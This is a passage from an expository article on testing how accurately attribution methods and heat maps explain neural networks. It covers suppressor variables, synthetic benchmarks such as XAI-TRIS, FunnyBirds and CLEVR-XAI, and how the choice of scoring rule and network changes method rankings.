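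*x*<sub>1</sub> = *s* + *d* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *d*

Here *d* is noise independent of *s*. Suppose it is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A model given only *x*<sub>1</sub> does best by guessing its sign, which is right about 58% of the time, and a model given only *x*<sub>2</sub> is right half the time whatever it guesses. But a model with both inputs can compute *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which always equals *s*. Statisticians call an input like *x*<sub>2</sub> a suppressor variable, because it carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input.

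If *s* = 1 and *d* = 5, the inputs are 6 and 5. These are the scores that several attribution methods give to the model *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>:

| Method | Score for *x*<sub>1</sub> | Score for *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −5 |
| Shapley value, inputs treated as independent | 6 | −5 |
| Shapley value, inputs treated as related | 0.62 | 0.38 |
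| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known. The two versions differ in what they assume about the inputs still unknown. If we treat the inputs as related, learning that *x*<sub>1</sub> = 6 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.24, and learning *x*<sub>2</sub> then raises it to 1. In the other order, learning *x*<sub>2</sub> changes nothing, and learning *x*<sub>1</sub> then raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of *x*<sub>2</sub> is the average of 0.76 and 0, or 0.38.

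Pattern measures how each input varies with the model's output across the training data. The output here is always *s*, which is unrelated to *x*<sub>2</sub>, so *x*<sub>2</sub> scores zero.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version, in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. Most of the popular methods it studies give the suppressor a nonzero score. The few that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use statistics of the training data, although the table shows that this isn't always enough.

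Looking only at the highest scores doesn't solve the problem either. If someone recorded *x*<sub>2</sub> on a scale half as large, so that *x*<sub>2</sub> = *d*/2, the best model would be *x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub>. The gradient would then make the suppressor look twice as important as the input that contains the signal.

The same thing can happen in images. One version of XAI-TRIS blurs the background noise, so neighbouring pixels have nearly the same noise. A pixel just outside the T can then act as *x*<sub>2</sub>, because subtracting it from a pixel on the T removes most of the noise. The networks probably used such pixels. A linear classifier reached 100% accuracy with blurred noise, compared with about 90% with ordinary noise, even though the figures were fainter relative to the blurred noise. In a photograph, a patch of background could help a network correct for the lighting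 on an object.

### Is it a mistake to highlight a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that attribution methods should have the "statistical association property", at least for the purposes people usually have in mind. A method has this property if it gives a nonzero score only to inputs that are associated with the label.

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly conclude that age was related to the disease. Likewise, the weight a hiring model puts on an applicant's sex doesn't by itself show whether the model is discriminating or removing the effect of sex from another input.

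Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model "uses" a suppressor at all, since real-world changes in the noise *d* don't affect its output. If *d* changes from 5 to 2 in our example, the inputs change from 6 and 5 to 3 and 2, but the output is still 1.

The opposing argument is that the model does depend on *x*<sub>2</sub>. If we set *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 and leave *x*<sub>1</sub> at 6, the output rises from 1 to 6. Setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 in every example lowers accuracy from 100% to 58% and raises the average squared error from 0 to 25, almost as high as the 26 we get from setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 instead. A developer who trusted a score of zero and deleted *x*<sub>2</sub> would make the model much less accurate.

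*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) interprets attributions as measures of how much an input influenced a prediction, such as the decision on a particular loan application. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every input the model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, but they argue that no single explanation can meet both this need and those of a doctor or a regulator.

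Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They compared the version that treats inputs as independent with the one that treats them as related, and found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. This makes sense because a loan applicant is affected by what the model does, whereas a biologist wants to learn about the organism.

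I think both sides are right about different questions. The correct score is zero if the question is whether *x*<sub>2</sub> contains information about *s*, but a score of −5 is reasonable if the question is whether the output depends on the value supplied for *x*<sub>2</sub>. Problems arise when someone calculates an answer to one question and reads it as an answer to the other. The minus sign doesn't prevent this mistake, because a negative score can also mean that an input is evidence for the other class.

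A benchmark that scores methods against ground truth about the data will penalize a method for reporting a suppressor that the network uses. Such a benchmark fairly tests whether the method finds informative inputs, but not whether it describes the network accurately.

*Feature salience* (2026) applies the same reasoning to watermarks. An explanation may highlight a watermark only because the network removes the watermark's effect on the pixels underneath, so the highlight doesn't prove that the network has learned a shortcut, as people often assume. Testing the network on images without watermarks can help distinguish the two cases. The network should do worse if it relied on the watermark to identify the class, but may do just as well if it only cancelled the watermark's effect. In our example, removing the noise gives inputs of *s* and 0, and the model still gets every answer right.

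### Pixels that are informative only together

Ground truth about the data can miss pixels that matter only in combination. In the two-shapes task of Ricci and colleagues, any single pixel is equally likely to be black in "same" and "different" images. Testing pixels one at a time would therefore find no important pixels, even though the pixels together determine the answer. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this objection to all measures that consider each input separately.

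It also affects one of the XAI-TRIS tasks. Each image contains a T and an L, and the program either adds each figure to the background or subtracts it. The class depends on whether the program treated both figures the same way. Since it adds the T in half the images of each class, a pixel on the T carries no information about the class by itself. Clark and colleagues say their ground truth for this task is equivalent to the 2021 definition, which isn't true if we test single pixels. Elsewhere they also allow inputs that are associated with the label "by construction", which covers the T and the L.

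A definition that counted any pixel that adds information when combined with others would also include the suppressor, since *x*<sub>2</sub> adds information when combined with *x*<sub>1</sub>. The two cases differ because the program drew the T and the L according to the label but drew the noise without regard to it. The designers of a synthetic benchmark know how the program made each image, but no such record exists for a photograph.

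### Leaving only one usable cue

The easiest way to make the two kinds of ground truth agree is to remove every cue except one. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, includes images of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every combination of object, colour and background appears equally often, so the background doesn't help predict the object, and an accurate network must be using the object itself.

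This approach works with ordinary trained networks, but it assumes that the designers have found every cue. The black-pixel flaw in the two-shapes images shows how easily they can miss one. Even when only one cue is informative, a network may use the background as a suppressor, which is possible in the blurred XAI-TRIS images.

The network may also use only part of the cue, such as one edge of a shape. One remedy is to measure only what share of the highlighting falls on the correct pixels, without penalizing a map for leaving some out. Clark and colleagues include such a score. However, a map that highlights a single pixel of the T would get a perfect score, even if the network used the whole figure.

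The reasoning also fails when the network gives a wrong answer, because it may have used something other than the intended cue. *AGOP-IxG* therefore scores explanations only on examples that the network classified correctly. Clark and colleagues also exclude misclassified images and require at least 80% accuracy from each network. This helps, but some correct answers can still be lucky guesses. On a task with two classes, a network that recognized 60% of the images and guessed on the rest would reach 80% accuracy, and a quarter of its correct answers would be guesses.

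### Building the network by hand

If researchers choose the weights themselves, they don't have to infer what the network uses. Most of XAI-Units works this way. Lee and colleagues pair generators for tables of numbers with small networks that they designed to follow the rule perfectly. They compare the pairs to unit tests in software, which check one small behaviour at a time. For example:

- **Interaction.** The weight of one input depends on another, as when salary matters more for some age groups in a credit score.
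- **Cancellation.** One input removes the effect of another. A normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.
- **Meaningful zeros.** An input matters most when it is zero, like a heart rate. Gradient × input misses it, just as it misses black pixels.
- **Irrelevant inputs.** Some inputs raise the scores of all classes equally, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities.

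With a trained network, a strange heat map could mean that the method is wrong or that the network learned something unexpected. A hand-built network removes the second possibility. Lee and colleagues also used their tests to find a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

But knowing every weight doesn't always determine the correct scores. Suppose a network outputs 1 when two inputs are both true and 0 otherwise. When both are true, changing either one to false reduces the output to 0, so each could get a score of 1. Shapley values would instead give each input 0.5. XAI-Units provides expected scores for this rule, but it lists the ground truth as unavailable for general true-or-false formulas, even though the researchers know exactly how those networks work.

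The correct importance score for an input can also depend on which output we want to explain. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 1, which the network converts to probabilities of 73% and 27%. An input that adds 5 to both class scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it matters if we are explaining the score for one class but not if we are explaining its probability.

The main assumption is that a method's performance on a tiny hand-built network is evidence of how it will perform on a trained one. A method could pass every test and still fail on a CNN with millions of weights, where many small effects combine. XAI-Units uses trained networks for its image tests, so those tests depend on the cue-removal argument described above. Other researchers have planted known circuits in larger networks, which brings the test conditions closer to those of large trained networks.

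### Changing the image and measuring the effect

Researchers can also train a network normally and find out what it uses by experiment. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023. Each of its 50 classes has its own combination of parts, such as the beak, wings and tail. The program can redraw a bird without one part and fill the gap with the background that the part was hiding. The ground truth for part *j* is

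*g*<sub>j</sub> = *f*(image) − *f*(image without part *j*)

where *f* is the network's output for the class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.3 after the wings are removed, the wings get 0.6.

Covering part of a photograph can introduce a new edge, as the mask over the garden spider probably did. Redrawing the bird avoids this. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble some of them.

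Unlike cue removal, this method doesn't require the network to be accurate, because it measures the causes of wrong and right answers in the same way. It also treats suppressors as part of the explanation, since it measures how the output changes when an input changes.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, to sequences of numbers that trace their outlines, and to tables. On the silhouettes, they measured how much each heat map overlapped with the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. The six methods averaged only 0.29 to 0.38. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, had the lowest overlap. But it scored best on a measure of whether the map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. It apparently highlighted the bird without assigning the right importance to each part.

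There are three reasons to be cautious about this kind of ground truth. The first is that it gives every pixel in a part the same value. If a network recognizes a wing only by its tip, a map that highlights just the tip is more accurate than the ground truth, but it will score lower than a map that highlights the whole wing.

Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose a network can identify a bird from either its beak or its tail. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get an importance score of zero, although the network needs at least one of them. Training on birds with missing parts could make this more common, since it rewards a network for identifying birds without relying on any particular part. Removing parts in pairs would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and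 researchers would still have to decide how to divide the credit between the parts.

The third concern is that some attribution methods calculate nearly the same thing as the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that many methods, like the ground-truth calculation, estimate importance by removing part of the input and measuring the change in the output. Such methods have an advantage if they remove the same parts in the same way.

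In the test on tables, each input has 101 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, and the ground truth is the change in the output when an input drops by one level (0.01). The gradient also measures the effect of a small change, so it should match this ground truth almost by definition. It scored 0.98, while the next best method scored 0.78 and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a baseline and the actual input, scored 0.64. This result doesn't show that the gradient would be the best way to explain the effect of removing an input entirely.

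## How accurate are heat maps when the answer is known?

No attribution method is the most accurate in every test with a known answer. Guided backpropagation did best on automaton images. The ranking on noisy pictures of T and L shapes changed with the task, the background and the network, and a simple edge filter sometimes beat nearly every method. Some of the disagreement comes from the two kinds of ground truth described above, but the choice of network, scoring rule and settings can also change a ranking.

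### How the methods compute a map

The plain gradient misses pixels whose effect on the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *b*, usually all zeros, to the actual image *x*. The score of pixel *i* is

*IG*<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> d*t*

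In the earlier example, a pixel has value 0.9 and its effect levels off at 0.5. If the output rises by the same amount as the pixel up to that point, the gradient is 1 for the first five-ninths of the path from 0 and 0 for the rest, so its average is about 0.56. Multiplying this average by 0.9 gives a score of 0.5, which is the pixel's whole contribution. But with a baseline of zeros, a pixel with value zero still gets no importance.

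Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change how the program computes the gradient. The program works backwards from the output to the pixels, and at each ReLU it either passes on the number it has reached or replaces it with zero. For the ordinary gradient, it passes the number on if the unit was active, meaning its input was positive. Deconvolution passes on any positive number, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation passes on a number only if it is positive and the unit was active.

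| Unit's input | Number from the layer above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because deconvolution ignores which units were active, its map depends less on the particular image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its total, they receive 3 and 1. Versions of LRP differ in how they treat negative contributions.

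LIME treats the network as a closed box. It divides the image into regions (or single pixels), hides random selections of them, and records the network's output each time. It then looks for weights *v*<sub>j</sub> that minimise

Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − Σ *v*<sub>j</sub>*z*<sub>j</sub>)² + *λ* Σ *v*<sub>j</sub>²

The outer sum is over the altered copies, and *z*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if region *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight *v*<sub>j</sub> is the importance of region *j*. The factor *π*(*z*) makes copies with little hidden count more, and *λ* discourages large weights.

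SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's formula with *λ* = 0 and a different *π* that gives most weight to copies with nearly everything hidden or nearly everything visible. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at points between the image and randomly chosen baselines.

Occlusion covers one small patch at a time with a fixed value and measures how much the output changes. Feature permutation instead replaces a pixel's value with the value from another image.

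### The quadrant test

Lei and colleagues tested these methods on 50-by-50 images made by elementary automata. They divided each image into four quadrants, left one intact, and shuffled the rows of the second, the columns of the third, and both in the fourth. The intact quadrant was always at the top left in the fixed version, while in the random version the program chose new positions for every image. The networks learned to tell these images from negative controls with nearly 100% accuracy.

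The researchers expected the intact quadrant to matter most, followed by the one with shuffled rows, the one with shuffled columns, and the fully shuffled one. They ranked shuffled rows above shuffled columns because an automaton updates a whole row at once. This is plausible for a rule like Rule 30. Shuffling 25 rows still leaves, on average, about one row directly below the row that produced it, which preserves a short stretch of the pattern, while shuffling columns rarely keeps three neighbouring columns together.

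A heat map's signal-to-noise ratio is the importance it assigns to the intact quadrant divided by the importance it assigns to the fully shuffled one. A map that assigns 50% of its importance to the intact quadrant and 10% to the fully shuffled one has a ratio of 5, and a map that assigns equal importance to both has a ratio of 1.

With fixed positions, several methods had a ratio of about 5 on VGG19, especially after full retraining. All the gradient-based methods except deconvolution passed the test on VGG19. On retrained GoogleNet and ResNet18, only two passed.

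With random positions, the ratios fell for every method, though less for retrained networks. Deconvolution's ratio was close to 1, so its maps were no better than chance. Guided backpropagation did best, followed by the plain gradient and input × gradient. Part of the fall may come from a flaw in the fixed-position version. Lei and colleagues found that fine-tuned VGG19 favoured the top left corner, where they had put the intact quadrant. A method could therefore get a good ratio on that network partly because its maps reflected this preference.

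Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation all failed, and Lei and colleagues call such methods "utterly inadequate". The settings may partly explain the failures. The occlusion patch measured only 3 by 1 and replaced pixels with zero. Covering a pixel that is already zero changes nothing, so about half the pixels in a typical rule 30 image could have no effect on their own. Feature permutation has a similar problem, because a pixel swapped between two black-and-white images often keeps the same value. LIME would have to estimate 2,500 weights if it treated every pixel separately. Larger patches might have helped these methods.

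### Which quadrants does the network use?

Lei and colleagues have ground truth about the data, since they know where the automaton's pattern is intact, but they assume that the network uses those regions. A network can solve the task using other regions, and a heat map that correctly shows this would fail their test.

The trick for rule 30 described earlier uses a single filter to detect a pattern that the rule forbids. A 50-by-50 control image contains about 150 copies of this pattern. An image with one intact quadrant contains only about 110, all in or next to the shuffled quadrants. A network could separate most of the images by counting copies, and could do better by counting several forbidden patterns. The filter is active only where it finds a copy, so the gradient would be almost zero throughout the intact quadrant. The heat map would correctly show how the network works, but its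 signal-to-noise ratio would be close to 0.

The high ratios on VGG19 suggest that the network did not work this way. A high ratio is reasonable evidence that the network uses the intact quadrant and that the method detects this, as long as the network has no preference for that position. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because either the method or the assumption could be wrong. The poor results on GoogleNet and ResNet18 therefore don't prove that the methods fail on those networks.

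The expected order of the quadrants also doesn't hold for every rule. Reordering the rows has no effect on the vertical stripes of rule 204, and reordering the columns only produces different vertical stripes. Lei and colleagues describe the last quadrant in two ways. If the program shuffled every pixel separately, the stripes would disappear. If it reordered whole rows and then whole columns, all four quadrants would contain vertical stripes.

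When positions were random, the methods gave the partly shuffled quadrants little importance. Lei and colleagues think the networks had probably not learned from these quadrants, because the intact quadrant was easier, but they can't rule out that the methods were too insensitive. They could check by replacing one quadrant at a time in the test images and measuring the change in the output, much as Shah and colleagues did with digits and photographs.

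### T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of Clark and colleagues, covers more methods and states its ground truth pixel by pixel. It has four tasks:

| Task | How the program draws the shapes |
|---|---|
| Linear | Adds a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | Uses the same positions, but the shape weakens the noise beneath it |
| Moving shapes | Adds a thinner T or L at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
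| XOR | Adds or subtracts both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign |

In the multiplicative task, the shape moves the noise closer to zero but doesn't make it brighter or darker on average. A weighted sum of the pixels can't detect the shape, so the network has to respond to how much the pixels vary.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise for each pixel, blurred noise, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. This gives 12 datasets, each with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model: logistic regression, a network with four fully connected layers, and a small CNN.

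They mainly use two scores. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of the total importance that falls on the correct pixels:

IMA = Σ<sub>correct pixels</sub> |*s*<sub>i</sub>| / Σ<sub>all pixels</sub> |*s*<sub>i</sub>|

The score based on the earth mover's distance (EMD) also considers how far away the misplaced importance is. It treats the map as a pile of sand and calculates the least work needed to move the sand into the shape of the ground truth:

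EMD score = 1 − (average distance moved) / (largest distance between two pixels)

The largest distance here is about 89 pixels. Suppose 70% of a map's importance is where it should be and the remaining 30% has to move 20 pixels. The average distance is 6 pixels, so the EMD score is 0.93, although the IMA is 0.7. EMD scores can therefore be high even when much of a map's importance is misplaced.

The IMA of a useless map, such as one that weights every pixel equally, also depends on the task. In the linear task, the T and L cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before the program softens their edges, so an equal-weight map gets an IMA of about 0.13. In the task with moving shapes, the single thin shape covers 64 pixels, so the same map scores far lower. Raw scores are therefore a fair way to compare methods only within the same task.

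No method was best throughout. Most did worse with blurred noise than with independent noise, as Clark and colleagues had predicted, because blurring lets background pixels act as suppressors. (People dispute whether highlighting a suppressor is a mistake, as the previous section explains.) The drop in IMA was clearest for moving shapes.

The researchers also scored four maps that don't use a network: two edge filters, random numbers, and the image itself with negative values removed. One of the edge filters, the Laplace filter, compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours, so it responds to sharp changes. With blurred noise, it beat nearly all the attribution methods on moving shapes and on XOR.

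The way the program draws the images explains much of this result. It blurs the noise over about 10 pixels but the shapes over only 1.5, so only the shapes have sharp edges. The moving shapes also stand out strongly, because Clark and colleagues increased the contrast until the networks could learn the task. They therefore advise some caution about the results on that task.

The filter's success shows how poorly the other maps indicated the shape. But the filter would produce the same map for an untrained network, so it doesn't explain the network's behavior. Because a high score on this benchmark can come from the image alone, a map's score is more informative when compared with a filter's.

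Two methods designed to handle suppressors, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. They estimate how the inputs to each unit vary with its output over many images, which is harder when the shape is in a different place each time. LIME did badly on all the tasks but better on a smaller version with 8-by-8 images, which have 64 pixels instead of 4,096.

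The quality of the heat maps also depended on the type of network, and could differ greatly between networks with similar accuracy. On moving shapes with blurred noise, some methods produced much better maps for the CNN than for the fully connected network, although the CNN was 100% accurate and the fully connected network 99.5%. With fixed shapes, in the multiplicative and XOR tasks, maps for the fully connected network were relatively better.

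### A method that reduces false highlights

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to keep suppressors out of heat maps for nonlinear networks. It starts with a local explanation, such as LIME's weights *w* for one image. These weights define a simple approximation of the network, whose output is the weighted sum *y* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>. PatternLocal then calculates *y* for training images similar to the one it is explaining, and scores each pixel by how closely it varies with *y*:

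*a*<sub>i</sub> = Cov(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*) / (Var(*y*) + *λ*)

They illustrate this with three inputs, built from two signals *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> and noise *d*:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *d*, *x*<sub>2</sub> = *s*<sub>2</sub> − *d* and *x*<sub>3</sub> = *d*

The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. An ideal model computes (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>)(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>), which equals *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>. If *s*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *s*<sub>2</sub> = −1, its gradient is −1 for *x*<sub>1</sub>, 2 for *x*<sub>2</sub> and 3 for *x*<sub>3</sub>, so the suppressor *x*<sub>3</sub> looks the most important. But the sum weighted by this gradient, −*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>3</sub>, equals −*s*<sub>1</sub> + 2*s*<sub>2</sub>. The noise cancels out, so *x*<sub>3</sub> doesn't vary with *y* and PatternLocal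 gives it a score of zero.

The calculation that gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero assumes that the inputs vary together among the similar images in the same way as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs instead vary almost independently and by similar amounts, so the scores become proportional to the original weights and the suppressor gets a high score again. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to include the relationship between the inputs.

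Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with six other attribution methods and two edge filters on XAI-TRIS, using the linear, XOR and moving-shape tasks with the two kinds of noise. They report the same two measures as errors, so lower is better. For the fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat every other method on XOR with either kind of noise, and on moving shapes with independent noise. On moving shapes with blurred noise, it beat the other attribution methods by a wide margin but matched the edge filters or did worse than them.

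The comparison gave PatternLocal an advantage. The researchers tuned each method's settings over 200 trials to match its maps as closely as possible to the ground truth on validation images. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings and LIME had one, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had none. This tuning isn't possible when explaining a real photograph, because there is no ground truth to compare the maps with.

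Another experiment suggests that PatternLocal's advantage does not come only from tuning. Gjølbye and colleagues kept the strength of the shapes constant on XOR and gradually replaced independent noise with blurred noise. The other methods got worse as the share of blurred noise rose, but PatternLocal stayed stable, as we would expect if it removes the effect of suppressors.

A method that uses the training data in this way is also well suited to ground truth about the data. If a network looks only at the left half of a T, the right half still varies with the output, because the two halves appear together. PatternLocal could then highlight the whole T. XAI-TRIS would reward that, but a test of which pixels the network uses would not. (On brain scans with artificial lesions, the ranking was less favourable to PatternLocal.)

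### Questions about a scene

An edge filter can find a shape when the image contains nothing else. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses scenes with several objects and a question that determines which of them matter. For example, if the network has to name the colour of the small metal cube, the correct map highlights that cube. If the question is about another object in the same scene, the correct map changes.

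The benchmark has 10,000 rendered images, each with 3 to 10 objects. The objects come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve comparing, counting or locating objects. Arras and colleagues trained a relation network on the original CLEVR images, then compared ten attribution methods on the new ones. They report that some of their findings contradict earlier comparisons.

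They use two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of importance that falls on the relevant objects, and Clark and colleagues later adapted it as IMA. Relevance rank accuracy is based on the highest-scoring pixels. If the relevant objects cover 500 pixels, it is the share of the 500 highest-scoring pixels that lie on those objects.

A map that ignores the question should do badly. If it highlights every object equally and the objects are the same size, its mass accuracy on a simple question is one-third with three objects and one-tenth with ten. An edge filter should therefore do much worse here than on XAI-TRIS. In photographs, by contrast, the object is often in the middle, and Arras and colleagues point out that choosing the central pixel does well on a common test of heat maps.

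Their test also uses the images unchanged, so it avoids the artificial edges that come from covering parts of a picture. But they have to assume that the network uses only the relevant objects. To find the only small metal cube, a network may need to check the other objects and rule them out. An object's shadow, which falls outside the object, can also reveal its shape. The test would count highlights there or on the other objects as errors, even if the network used those parts of the image.

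The scores also depend on how researchers combine the three numbers that a method gives each pixel, one for each colour channel. If these are 2, −2 and 0, adding them gives the pixel an importance of 0, while adding their absolute values gives 4. Arras and colleagues therefore tried several ways of combining them.

### Scoring whole parts of a bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) removes parts of the drawn birds introduced in the previous section to find out what the network uses. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The researchers randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as classes. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

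They compared 24 combinations of network and explanation method. For a heat map, they add up the importance inside each part. This lets them include explanations that aren't heat maps, such as those of networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples. They then score three qualities:

- **Completeness.** The explanation should name enough parts to identify the bird. Keeping only the named parts should preserve the network's answer, and removing them should change it.
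- **Correctness.** The importance of each part should match how much the output drops without it.
- **Contrastivity.** Explanations for two classes should highlight the parts that belong to each.

The overall score is the average of the three, so methods with different weaknesses can get the same result. Hesse and colleagues also report the network's accuracy and how little it depends on background objects. Without these two measures, a map that highlights everything would look good if the network responded to the entire picture.

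The correctness score can be unreliable when parts substitute for one another, as the previous section described. Based on the numbers above, if we remove a bird's tail, the chance that no other class has the same remaining four parts is about 86%, and if we remove its eyes, about 96%. An ideal network trained on birds with missing parts would therefore usually stay just as confident when one part is removed, and the differences that the explanation has to match could be small. Hesse and colleagues accept that their calculation treats each part separately, which real networks need not do.

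### Which score can we trust without a ground truth?

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds mainly to compare ways of scoring heat maps. Researchers need such scores for photographs, where they don't have a correct map. They do have one for the drawn images, so they can check whether accurate maps get high scores.

The program draws shapes from six classes with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. The test covers four networks, each about 99% accurate, and ten attribution methods. Five of the methods produce class activation maps (CAMs). A CAM is a weighted sum of the grids that a layer's filters produce, enlarged to the image's size. For a 224-pixel image, the grids in the last layers may be only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small shape, so the test uses an early layer.

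The measure of accuracy is the cosine similarity between the map *L* and the correct map *G*, which is 1 for a perfect match:

Σ *L*<sub>i</sub>*G*<sub>i</sub> / (√(Σ *L*<sub>i</sub>²) × √(Σ *G*<sub>i</sub>²))

One popular score, Average Drop, had the weakest correlation with accuracy. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

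A better score, ROAD, tracks the network's confidence as growing shares of the image are replaced with values blended from their surroundings. The test is run twice, starting once with the pixels the map ranks highest and once with the lowest. If the map is good, the network should lose confidence much faster when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first. But ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so when the researchers raised every value in one map to the power of 1/8, which makes faint areas much brighter, its score stayed at 0.71.

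They therefore propose ARCC, which combines ROAD with two other measures. One rewards maps that highlight little of the image, and the other rewards methods that produce a similar map when rerun on the image masked by the original map. The altered map's ARCC score fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On the drawn shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with accuracy, but on FunnyBirds it was about level with ROAD. Many of the drawn shapes are small, which may favour a score that rewards small highlights.

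### Why the rankings disagree

| Test | What counts as correct | Main measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrants (Lei and colleagues) | The intact quadrant | Ratio of importance in two quadrants | Guided backpropagation best with random positions, deconvolution at chance |
| XAI-TRIS (Clark and colleagues) | Pixels of the T and L | EMD and IMA | No overall winner, and an edge filter ahead of nearly all methods in two settings |
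| XAI-TRIS (Gjølbye and colleagues) | Pixels of the T and L | EMD and IMA, as errors | PatternLocal best on XOR, but not ahead of edge filters on moving shapes with blurred noise |
| CLEVR-XAI (Arras and colleagues) | Objects relevant to the question | Mass and rank accuracy | Some findings contradict earlier comparisons |
| FunnyBirds (Hesse and colleagues) | Mainly the effect of removing parts | Average of three qualities | Strengths and weaknesses vary across 24 combinations |
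| *Where's Waldo?* (*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*) | Pixels of the shape | Cosine similarity | Compares scores, with ARCC the closest to accuracy |

The scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the correct shape has 100 pixels in a 64-by-64 image. The table scores three imperfect maps, choosing at random between pixels with equal importance:

| Map | Share of importance on the shape | Share of the top 100 pixels on the shape | Cosine similarity |
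|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the shape and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| The whole shape and an equally bright patch of the same size elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The whole shape at full brightness, with a faint haze (0.1) everywhere else | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The quarter shape scores best and the hazy map worst by share of importance, but the other two measures reverse this order. A method that leaves a little importance on every pixel will therefore score poorly on IMA but may score very well on rank accuracy. Scoring whole parts, as in FunnyBirds, penalizes blurry maps less than scoring single pixels does, as long as most of the blur stays within the right part.

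Differences between networks are just as large. On ImageNet photographs, DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image, had the best base ARCC score of the ten methods on VGG11 (0.54). On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, DeepLift had the worst score (0.07) and ScoreCAM, a CAM method, had the best (0.41). These scores estimate accuracy without a known answer, but they are consistent with the large differences between networks in the quadrant test and XAI-TRIS. Ground truth about the data is the same for every network, so we can't use it to tell whether a change in score comes from the method or the network.

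How a benchmark defines ground truth also affects which methods score well. The plain gradient, for instance, suits the small-change test of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues but scores lower on XAI-TRIS when it highlights a suppressor.

LIME is the clearest example of a method whose results depend on settings. It failed the quadrant test and did badly on the larger XAI-TRIS images, but it improved on 8-by-8 images. When Gjølbye and colleagues simplified the larger images before applying LIME, a low-rank approximation helped a lot, but grouping the pixels into square blocks made the maps worse. Any ranking that includes LIME therefore depends on how the researchers divided the image.

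## Can people and tools find a mechanism that was planted in a network?

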